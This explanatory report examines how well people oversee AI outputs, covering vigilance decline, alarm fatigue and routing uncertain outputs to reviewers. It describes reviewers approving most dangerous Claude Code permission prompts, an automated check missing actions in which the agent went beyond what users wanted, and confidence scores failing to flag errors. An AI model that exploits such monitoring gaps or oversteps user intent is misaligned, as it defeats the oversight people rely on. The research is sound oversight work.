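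The size of the decline depends on the task. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports an experiment in which people had to hold back a response whenever a particular stimulus appeared. Over four blocks, their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% in a demanding version of the task but stayed at about 65% in an easier one.

These experiments are more like watching an AI agent's activity for a rare mistake than like checking flags. A flag shows the reviewer where to look and usually stays on the screen, so a tired reviewer is more likely to check it too quickly than to overlook it. We therefore can't use the published effect sizes to predict how many errors a reviewer will miss in the fourth hour of checking flags.

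Breaks are still a sensible precaution, though they leave less time for checking. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. These breaks would take up about six minutes of each hour, enough time for two to three fact-checks at a rate of 25.2 an hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests dividing long oversight tasks into shifts and rotating people between tasks.

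### What an interruption costs

Many reviewers have other work and stop it when a flag arrives. The time they lose includes the time they need to find their place again. This is very short in simple laboratory tasks. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, a 2025 experiment with tasks of a few steps, people took 485 to 639 milliseconds longer over the next step after an interruption, depending on when it came. At that rate, 116 interruptions a day would add about a minute of delay.

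Interruptions can be much more disruptive when a person has to keep track of something that changes. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* reports an experiment in which people followed moving dots on a screen. The longer the interruption, the fewer dots they identified correctly afterwards and the longer they took to resume. After a 30-second interruption, they correctly identified an average of 2.53 dots, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing.

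Interruptions can also cause errors. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* found no increase in errors in tasks with three or four steps, but notes that earlier studies with longer sequences did find one. This is probably because people lose their place more easily in a longer sequence, which may also happen to a reviewer partway through a long report. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* describes the choices for a radiologist who returns to a half-read case. They can start again, which takes time but gives them a second chance to spot something, or carry on from where they think they stopped, which risks skipping part of the case. They can also go back over only the last few steps.

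More frequent interruptions don't always make each one more harmful. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* reports that people who were interrupted more often became faster and made fewer sequence errors on interrupted tasks, but became slower on uninterrupted ones. This may be because they took more care to remember their place in case they were interrupted.

The load calculation should include the time a reviewer needs to get back into the work. Suppose each fact-check takes two minutes and 23 seconds, plus a minute to find the right document and recall what it is about. At 14.5 flags an hour, the extra minute raises the load from 0.58 to 0.82, and the average time until a flag is checked from 5.6 minutes to about 18. Checking flags from the same document together would save some of this time.

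### Why no hourly number fits every task

Even within one plant, some alarms take far longer to handle than others. Hollifield compares two. If a pump has stopped, the operator restarts it or starts the spare, and can deal with several such alarms in ten minutes. If a tank with three inlets and three outlets is too full, the operator has to work out which flow or combination of flows is wrong, and might be able to handle only a few such alarms in an hour.

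The differences between kinds of review are even larger. The table uses times from the experiments above and from two described earlier, the British mammography study and the test of highlighting in Python code.

| Task | Time per item | Items per hour | Time for 116 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling a simulated alarm at the highest rate | 26 seconds | 138 | 50 minutes |
| Reading a mammogram with four or more marks | 34 seconds | 106 | 1.1 hours |
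| Fact-checking a sentence | 2 minutes 23 seconds | 25 | 4.6 hours |
| Fact-checking a sentence with lower AI confidence | 4 minutes 14 seconds | 14 | 8.2 hours |
| Correcting a short program with likely edits highlighted | 8 minutes 36 seconds | 7 | 16.6 hours |

The last figure would have been higher if the researchers had not stopped the programmers after ten minutes. The times also reflect different standards of work, since many of the programs still failed some tests when the programmers finished.

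Experience matters too, but perhaps only when alarms come quickly. In the pipeline simulator, professionals and students performed about equally well at 10 alarms per ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. A trial at a comfortable pace could therefore miss large differences between reviewers.

An office can estimate its own limit from the time its reviewers need for a proper check of a flagged output, including the time to get back into the work:

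flags per hour = 60 × share of time available × highest acceptable load / minutes per flag

If a reviewer can spend half of each hour on flags and the office wants checking to fill at most 80% of that time, the reviewer has 24 minutes an hour for checking. The reviewer can check about ten flags in that time at the fact-checkers' overall pace, but fewer than six at their pace on lower-confidence sentences. The same reviewer could handle 55 alarms that take 26 seconds each.

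## What happens when most flags are false alarms?

A reviewer with time to check every flag may still ignore many of them if most of the earlier ones were false alarms, as 98 of the 116 flags in the running example are. This is the cry-wolf effect. Hospital staff usually call it alarm fatigue, although tiredness is only one possible cause.

### Responding as often as alarms are real

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarises two laboratory experiments from 1995. In one, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the alarms were real, but slowly when only 25% were. In the other, alarms were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Only about one person in ten answered all the alarms or none of them, while most answered a larger share when more of them were real. This is called probability matching, and students in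 the chemical-plant experiment did the same with yellow warnings.

Matching does worse than the better of the two extremes, answering every alarm or ignoring every alarm, unless exactly half the alarms are real. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are real, nothing distinguishes them from the others, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who ignores every alarm makes 30 mistakes. Someone who matches answers 30 alarms at random, of which about 9 are real and 21 are false, and misses the other 21 real ones, for a total of about 42 mistakes.

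| Share of alarms that are real | Mistakes per 100 alarms, answering none | Answering a matching share | Answering all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 90 |
| 25% | 25 | 38 | 75 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 75 | 38 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 18 | 10 |

Matching does worse because answering any randomly chosen alarm has the same expected effect. The person should answer every alarm if answering one reduces the expected harm, and none if it increases the expected harm.

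Answering every alarm can be better than ignoring them all when a miss does much more harm than a needless response, as with the hazardous containers. Suppose 10% of 100 alarms are real and a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless response. Ignoring all the alarms then does as much harm as 200 needless responses, matching (answering 10% of them) does as much as 189, and answering them all does as much as 90. In the running example, a reviewer who matched would open about 18 of the 116 flags and find about 3 of the 18 errors.

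Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarms on 56 students in the same simulated plant. They changed only the base rate, as Wiczorek and Manzey did in 2010, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real, depending on the group. By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of the alarms when 10% were real, and almost all of them when 70% or 90% were.

At the lower levels, these averages look like matching, but they hide large differences between people. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. Those who answered some tended to answer a larger share of alarms than were real. When half the alarms were real, for example, they answered 66%. A manager who looked only at a team's average response rate could therefore overlook a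 reviewer who had stopped opening flags.

### When people can check first

Those students had to decide without further information, but someone who reviews AI outputs can usually look at the evidence. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Each check kept the students from their other task for about eight seconds.

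When students could check alarms, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. They checked most alarms even when nine in ten were false, and checking was the most common response in every group except the one whose alarms were 90% real. Students in the group with 90% false alarms made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% in the group with 90% real alarms, where students often ordered a repair without checking. Checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with the most false alarms, students completed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks.

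Making the check slower had little effect. When it took about 14 seconds, only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. Adding a third task had more effect, and students whose alarms were 90% false ignored many more of them. Of the 12 students in this group, 3 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. But checking was still the most common response when 50% or 70% of the alarms were false.

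This is encouraging for AI review because it suggests people will tolerate many false flags if they can resolve each one and are not too busy. However, even the slower check took a small fraction of the two to four minutes people needed to fact-check a sentence. The check also gave a definite answer every time, and the students worked for minutes rather than over several shifts.

### Three explanations for alarm fatigue

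Researchers disagree about why people stop responding to alarms. One explanation is desensitisation, in which repeated exposure to an alarm dulls the response. If so, responses should decline with exposure even if the alarm's accuracy stays the same.

Another explanation is overload. People have too much to do or too many alarms to sort through, so they respond to fewer alarms. If so, response rates should fall when more arrives at once and recover when there is less to do.

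The remaining explanation is that people respond reasonably to a low positive predictive value. They have learned that most alarms need no action, so they spend their time elsewhere. If so, they should still respond quickly to the kinds of alarm that are usually real or especially dangerous.

The student experiments help separate these explanations. At the published rates, the checker raised about 42 alarms per 100 containers in the group with the lowest predictive value and about 72 in the group with the highest. Students in the group with the lowest value ignored the most alarms despite receiving the fewest, so the total number can't explain their behaviour. They had also seen more false alarms, but students who received the same mix of true and false alarms checked most of them when they could, so false alarms had not made students stop paying attention. Students ignored alarms when they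 couldn't check an unreliable alarm, or when checking would have interfered with other work.

### How quickly nurses respond

Hospital monitors produce far more alarms than the students faced. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, a study from August 2026, cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, or one every 105 seconds. The number can reach 1,503. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review by Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, reports 150 to 400 alarms per patient during a nurse's shift, and that as many as 85–99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant.

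Published figures vary partly because "false" and "needing no action" mean different things. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. A valid alarm may still need no action, for example when a real drop in oxygen corrects itself within seconds. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less.

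*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, a 2015 study by Bonafide, Lin and colleagues at an American children's hospital, measured whether alarms were valid and whether they needed action. In intensive care, 75.6% of alarms about a patient's condition were valid, but only 12.9% needed action. On an ordinary ward, 38.9% were valid and 1.0% needed action. AI flags can have the same problem. A flag may correctly mark a sentence as uncertain, and the reviewer may still find nothing to change.

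The researchers filmed 36 nurses for a total of 210 hours and measured how long they took to enter or look into the patient's room after a potentially critical alarm. They included only alarms that sounded when no clinician was with the patient. The table groups the response times by how many alarms needing no action the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
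|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In a statistical model, nurses responded significantly more slowly in the two groups with more earlier alarms than in the group with the fewest. On the ward, after 80 or more earlier alarms, nurses still answered half of the new ones about as quickly as before, but took nearly an hour or longer to answer a quarter of them. This could mean that nurses were choosing which alarms to answer.

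The study was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or differences between patients. The highest intensive-care group contained only 27 alarms. A nurse who has just checked a restless child several times may also know that the next alarm was probably caused by the child moving again.

A larger study by the same team did adjust for such factors, and the association did not recur. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 100 patients' monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action, or about one in 235. The team reviewed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The number of alarms needing no action in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Other factors did:

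| Situation | Typical response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a potentially lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if they had not |
| Nurse had only one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two |
| Nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with a year or more |

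Nurses' responses differed by type of alarm and by whether the patient had needed intervention earlier, which suggests that nurses judge which alarms are likely to matter. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) also reports that nurses decide how to respond based on the clinical situation. The difference by number of patients is consistent with overload. Experienced nurses may respond more slowly because years of alarms have desensitised them, but they may also have learned which alarms can wait.

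Ignoring alarms that are usually false can be reasonable and still be dangerous. Someone who ignored all 11,745 alarms would have been right 99.6% of the time but would have missed every patient who needed help. Nurses protect patients by responding differently to different alarms, which they can do because alarms for lethal rhythms are a recognisable group. A reviewer has no such cue if all the AI's flags look the same.

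### Why doctors override alerts

Electronic health records also show written alerts, such as a warning that two drugs interact. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research which found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. The 2017 study tested whether overload or desensitisation better explains alert fatigue, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

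The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Acceptance did not depend on how many patients or appointments a clinician had, but it was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Ancker and colleagues conclude that clinicians accepted fewer reminders because useful information was hard to find among repeated, less useful messages, not because they had more work.

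If each additional reminder really does cause acceptance to fall by 30%, adding reminders beyond three per appointment would reduce the total number that a clinician acts on. Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of reminders when there is one per appointment. With two, the rate falls to 28%, which is 0.56 accepted reminders per appointment. With three, it is about 20%, or 0.59 accepted. With four, it is 14%, and the number accepted falls to 0.55.

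The study compared clinicians who averaged different numbers of reminders instead of adding reminders to the same appointments, so it doesn't establish three as a limit. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per appointment accepted more reminders, though overload should have made them accept fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect this reflects unmeasured differences between patients, which could also have affected the other results.

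To test desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. These results give little support for desensitisation, but they don't rule it out, because clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may already have become desensitised to reminders in general. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

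Overrides of repeated alerts are hard to interpret because the clinician may be inattentive or may be sticking to an earlier decision. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. A doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to change that decision when the prescription comes up for renewal.

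### What the 2026 reviews add

Recent reviews confirm that alarms are a burden but often assume an explanation for it. Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, define alarm fatigue as desensitisation and call its most dangerous form "conditioned inattention", but a definition can't establish the cause. They cite 80 deaths among 98 serious alarm-related events reported in the United States between 2009 and 2012. They also cite Bonafide and colleagues for the claim that 10–20% of alarms need intervention, which matches the 2015 figure for intensive care but not the 1% figure for the ward.

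A July 2026 review of medication alerts, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, likewise treats frequent overrides and a shift to less careful thinking as a single phenomenon. In a British study it describes, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared different nurses at one time, so the number of alerts may not have caused the difference.

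By contrast, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, warns against treating an override as evidence of fatigue or unsafe care. The clinician may have had a good reason for it or seen the same message before. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from February 2026, one clinician reported no fatigue from ineffective alerts because staff did not rely on them.

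Alarms can also harm staff who do respond. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a November 2026 review, cites research in which 75–79% of intensive-care nurses had alarm-related stress and sleep disturbance. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026), a review of 67 studies, found that wearable monitors helped staff notice deteriorating patients earlier, but that alarm overload was among the difficulties. More sensitive monitoring can therefore bring both earlier detection and a heavier alarm burden.

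What might help depends on the cause. A new colour or sound might counter desensitisation, but it would not fix a low predictive value. A hospital could reduce overload by showing fewer alerts at once or giving staff more time. If people are responding reasonably to poor alarms, the alarms have to become more informative, for example by showing which are most likely to be real. The evidence most clearly supports low predictive value and overload acting together. In the student experiments, participants began to ignore checkable alarms in large numbers only when nine in ten alarms were false and participants also had more work to do.

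*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a 2025 study at one hospital, found that 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. When the hospital removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that those alerts had done little good.

### Missing rare errors

When real problems are rare, people searching for them also miss a larger share, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people looked for tools among other objects in an image. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

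This happens partly because people who rarely find anything stop searching each image sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Both habits save effort and reduce false reports, but they lead to more misses. The cry-wolf effect, by comparison, is about whether someone responds to an alarm at all. A reviewer who opens every flag could still miss errors because they expect to find nothing.

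Flags change how common errors are in the outputs a reviewer examines. In the running example, errors make up 2% of all outputs, but about 16% of the flagged ones and 0.2% of the rest. Flags should therefore reduce the low-prevalence effect for the outputs they mark, but make it worse for any spot checks of the rest.

The effect also means that some experiments overstate how well people catch errors in ordinary review. In the experiments with logic puzzles and medical questions described earlier, half of the AI answers were wrong. A person who knows or senses that errors are common will probably check more carefully than someone who has just approved 100 correct outputs.

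### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

People who supervise AI agents often review many requests in a row that need no intervention. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Most of these commands are safe, so a permission prompt resembles a flag with very low predictive value.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of how well people use these prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

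The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An AI classifier that automatically judges each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases where the two disagreed are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
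| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed. Requiring both a person and the check to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who behaved like these testers would therefore have added almost no protection beyond the automated check.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's catch rate stayed the same. Desensitisation could cause this decline, but so could learning, since someone who has seen 50 safe prompts has reason to expect another. Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected safe commands, so we can't tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or had stopped reading.

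The study's design may also exaggerate the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so careless testers could be more common among the late cases. Long sessions may also have involved different work from short ones. A better test would show each person several dangerous commands at random points, although catching the first might make them more alert to the rest.

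The overall rate of 13.6% is more reliable, because with this many testers, chance alone would be unlikely to move it by more than about two percentage points. But it may not apply to programmers working on their own projects. The testers had no valuable code to protect, which could have made them less careful, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful.

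Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the study when it made the automated check the default for many customers. An independent replication would be valuable, especially one that includes subtler dangers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

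Figures from ordinary use fit the experiment but are harder to interpret. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% if 1% of the commands were dangerous, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit. They may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them and their objections are more often useful, although they can also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

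Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts, which spared them false alarms at the risk of missing a real one. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point either turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is only weak support for the experiment's main result, because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and may have used them for different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

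None of the prompts in the experiment included a confidence score or any other sign that one command was more doubtful than another. The study therefore shows how badly people can perform when nearly every command triggers a prompt, but not how they would respond to a few well-chosen flags.

As in the running example, a low base rate would keep most flags false even with a more accurate check. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 89% of the dangerous ones while wrongly stopping 0.4% of the safe ones, the rate Anthropic's earlier post gives for real use. It would stop about five commands per 1,000, and about four of those would be safe. But a person would have to review only those five commands instead of all 1,000.

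## Which outputs should be sent to a person?

When a person has to approve every output, most of their attention goes to outputs that don't need it. The alternative is routing, also called deferral, in which software determines whether each AI answer stands or a person decides instead. In the simplest version, developers pick a threshold, accept every answer that scores above it and send the rest to people. The share sent to people is the escalation rate.

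The software applies the score, so nobody has to interpret it. But someone still has to choose which outputs to send to a person, and sending one helps only if that person is more likely than the AI to get it right.

### How much routing can gain

As the earlier example of 100 cases showed, the gain in accuracy depends on the share of outputs sent to people, r, and on how often people (H) and the AI (A) are right on that share:

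gain = r × (H − A)

Routing outputs to people doesn't change the AI's accuracy on the outputs it keeps, so the gain depends only on the outputs people receive. People who are less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the result if they do better on that share. They can only add accuracy where the AI would have been wrong. If 5% of outputs go to people and the AI would have been right on 60% of those, even a perfect reviewer adds only two percentage points to overall accuracy.

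When a person takes over some of the AI's outputs, H − A is the share of those outputs where the person corrects an error minus the share where the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Errors that both would make remain whoever decides. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this overlap for an AI judge, JEV, that passes its less confident verdicts to a stronger AI instead of a person. JEV made 75 errors on one benchmark, and the stronger model, GPT-6, made 15 of the same ones, so passing on every verdict could have repaired at most 60.

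### Routing fact-checks

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had rated every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

The AI in the experiment was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, dropped the runs with formatting mistakes (about a third) and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. There were two possible verdicts, so the score could range from 0.5 to 1.

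The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right on 75.1% working alone and 80.6% when several rated each sentence and the majority decided. But people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence score was 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

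The formula gives the same result. The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, and 14.6% of the 10.8-point difference is 1.6 points, or about 30 more correct answers. Sending every sentence to people would have lowered accuracy by about seven points. The published figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%.

In a later experiment, raters saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict. Their majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, 24 points better than the AI. The formula predicts that this would raise overall accuracy by 3.5 points, to 91.2%. Jain and colleagues report 91.3%, and rounding explains the difference.

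Much of this gain depended on having several people rate each sentence. In a separate test, single raters without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, which would have added only one point to overall accuracy. In the later experiment, single raters with the evidence were right on 75.1%, which would have added about two points. An office that assigns one reviewer to each output should expect a gain closer to one or two points.

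The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so it might do less well on new ones. The later experiment was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may account for some of the rise from 71.3% to 84.5%.

### What people should see after routing

Before that experiment, Jain and colleagues compared ten ways of presenting routed sentences, each with its own group of about 72 raters. One group had no help from the AI. Eight groups saw different combinations of its search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The remaining group saw a debate, with one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

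Only the display of search results with selected evidence significantly improved accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Search results alone made almost no difference. Accuracy was lowest with the debate, at 64.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and raters may have ignored it.

The published results also show how accurate raters were when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. We can use these figures to work out how many of the AI's errors the raters corrected and how many cases they got wrong that the AI had got right. The last row of the table is approximate.

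| What raters saw | AI errors corrected, per 100 sentences | Right AI answers lost, per 100 sentences | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 24.3 | 17.4 | 6.9 |
| Search results and evidence | 25.3 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 17.8 | 8.5 | 9.3 |

Raters who saw the evidence corrected as many of the AI's errors as raters without help, and overturned fewer of its right answers. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters keep even more of its right answers, but also accept errors they would have caught alone. This over-reliance was significant when raters saw the reasoning and verdict, with or without the confidence score, and when they saw only the verdict and the score. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on the AI's errors, but not significantly.

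Routing makes over-reliance more harmful because it sends people the outputs the AI is more likely to get wrong. The AI was wrong on about 12% of all the sentences, but on nearly 40% of those that reached people. A display that works well across all outputs can therefore be a poor choice for the routed ones. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them when the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy.

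Once raters had gained experience, showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference. In a later round, the accuracy of single unaided raters on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 routed sentences, their accuracy was 74.1%, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered it to 70.0%. With majority votes, overall accuracy was 90.3% when the routed sentences went to unaided raters, 90.5% when raters saw the evidence, and 88.9% when they saw the full display.

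An office would therefore have to repeat the comparison as its reviewers improve and when it replaces the AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, and a newer model would probably get more of those 280 sentences right. Sending them to people would then help less, unless people had improved as well.

### Why the least confident outputs may be the wrong ones

A low score indicates that the AI may be wrong, but not that a person would be right. An office might have 300 readings of handwritten records, some certain and some uncertain, and time to check only 100.

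| Kind of entry (100 of each) | AI right | Person right | Gain from sending all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink too faded to read | 50% | 52% | 2 |
| Local place names | 70% | 95% | 25 |
| Clearly written numbers | 98% | 99% | 1 |

If the AI's scores match its accuracy, a threshold sends the faded entries to a person first, which adds two right answers, whereas sending the place names would add 25.

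*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of choosing which outputs to send to a person by the model's confidence alone to work published in 1970. Newer methods, called learning to defer, also estimate how likely a person is to be right on each case, then give the case to the person or the model, whichever is more likely to be right. Unlike a simple confidence threshold, these methods need records of people's past decisions on similar cases.

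The harm from an error matters too, as does the cost of a check. Let h and a be the chances that the person and the AI are right on one output, m the harm from an error, and c the cost of the person's time. Sending the output is worthwhile when

(h − a) × m > c

If a person is 10 percentage points more likely than the model to be right, checking an output is worth up to $20 when an error would cost $200, but only up to $2 when an error would cost $20.

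Some systems let the AI decide which outputs to send to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested language models that could either carry out a decision or hand it to a person, in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. The models differed widely in how readily they handed decisions over, and larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. An office's review workload could therefore depend heavily on which model it uses, even if the instructions are the same.

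The same reasoning applies to choosing which parts of a decision to send to a person. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) had an AI rate scientific papers on ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. They then used a rule to choose which aspects a person should assess, and a statistical model to predict each paper's final review score from all the ratings. In the simplest version, the value of asking a person about an aspect depends on how much that aspect affects the final score and how much uncertainty remains after the AI's rating.

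Suppose novelty has a weight of 0.5 in the final score and the AI's rating of it is typically off by one point, while clarity has a weight of 0.1 and the AI's rating is typically off by two. The novelty error shifts the final score by 0.5 points and the clarity error by only 0.2, so the person should assess novelty even though the AI is less certain about clarity. On about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, Tan and colleagues' method predicted reviewers' scores about as well as full human review did, using 20–30% of the human assessments. The test did not measure whether those scores were right.

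### Where confidence fails to pick out errors

All this assumes that the AI's score helps predict its errors, and whether it does depends on the task. In a small 2026 comparison of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, covering 2,004 decisions, confidence was a useful guide on structured questions but had little value on a software engineering benchmark. These models are no longer recent, so the difference between the domains is more informative than the exact figures.

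*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in five models working as healthcare agents. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. Confidence ranked errors at about chance level for one model (AUROC 0.48) and somewhat better than chance for the other four (0.67 to 0.77). But when the researchers tuned a rule that used confidence alone, they found no threshold worth using, and the rule left every model's decisions unchanged.

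Confident errors can also make a system seem to work better than it does. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) examined a small model that could escalate programming tasks to a larger one. The small model solved 62.3% of 257 tasks and the larger one solved 80.9%, so escalating tasks could raise accuracy substantially. But as the share of confidently wrong answers grew, the small model escalated less often and accuracy fell. A manager who tracked only the escalation rate might have mistaken its decline for an improvement.

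Code allows a better signal than the model's stated confidence because it can be run. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a method that generates several programs for the same task, runs them and groups those that behave alike. A larger top group means higher confidence. At one threshold, the system answered 36.8% of the benchmark tasks with a residual error of 2%. At a stricter one, it answered 15.6% and made no errors. The signal was reliable, but these thresholds left 63% and 84% of the tasks to be solved another way. The method also assumes that each task has only one correct behaviour, but many real programming tasks have more than one.

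Long tasks pose another problem for a score attached to the final output, because the mistake may have happened much earlier. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The first error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and its visible result typically followed about two-thirds of a run later. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the detailed annotation, and the researchers did not test confidence scores. Still, the pattern suggests that a person who sees only doubtful final outputs will often step in too late, and that a check partway through could have used evidence already available.

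An office can check whether its scores are useful by testing them on its own work. *JEV-as-a-Judge* recommends having both the first judge and the fallback decide a small set of outputs with known answers, then choosing the threshold from the results. If no threshold is good enough, everything goes to the fallback. The same procedure works when the fallback is a person, but a set that is too small may not show which of the two is more accurate. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 low-scoring outputs and the person on 70, the true difference could be about 13 points higher or lower than the measured 10, assuming their errors are unrelated. With 400 outputs, the margin falls to about 6.5 points.

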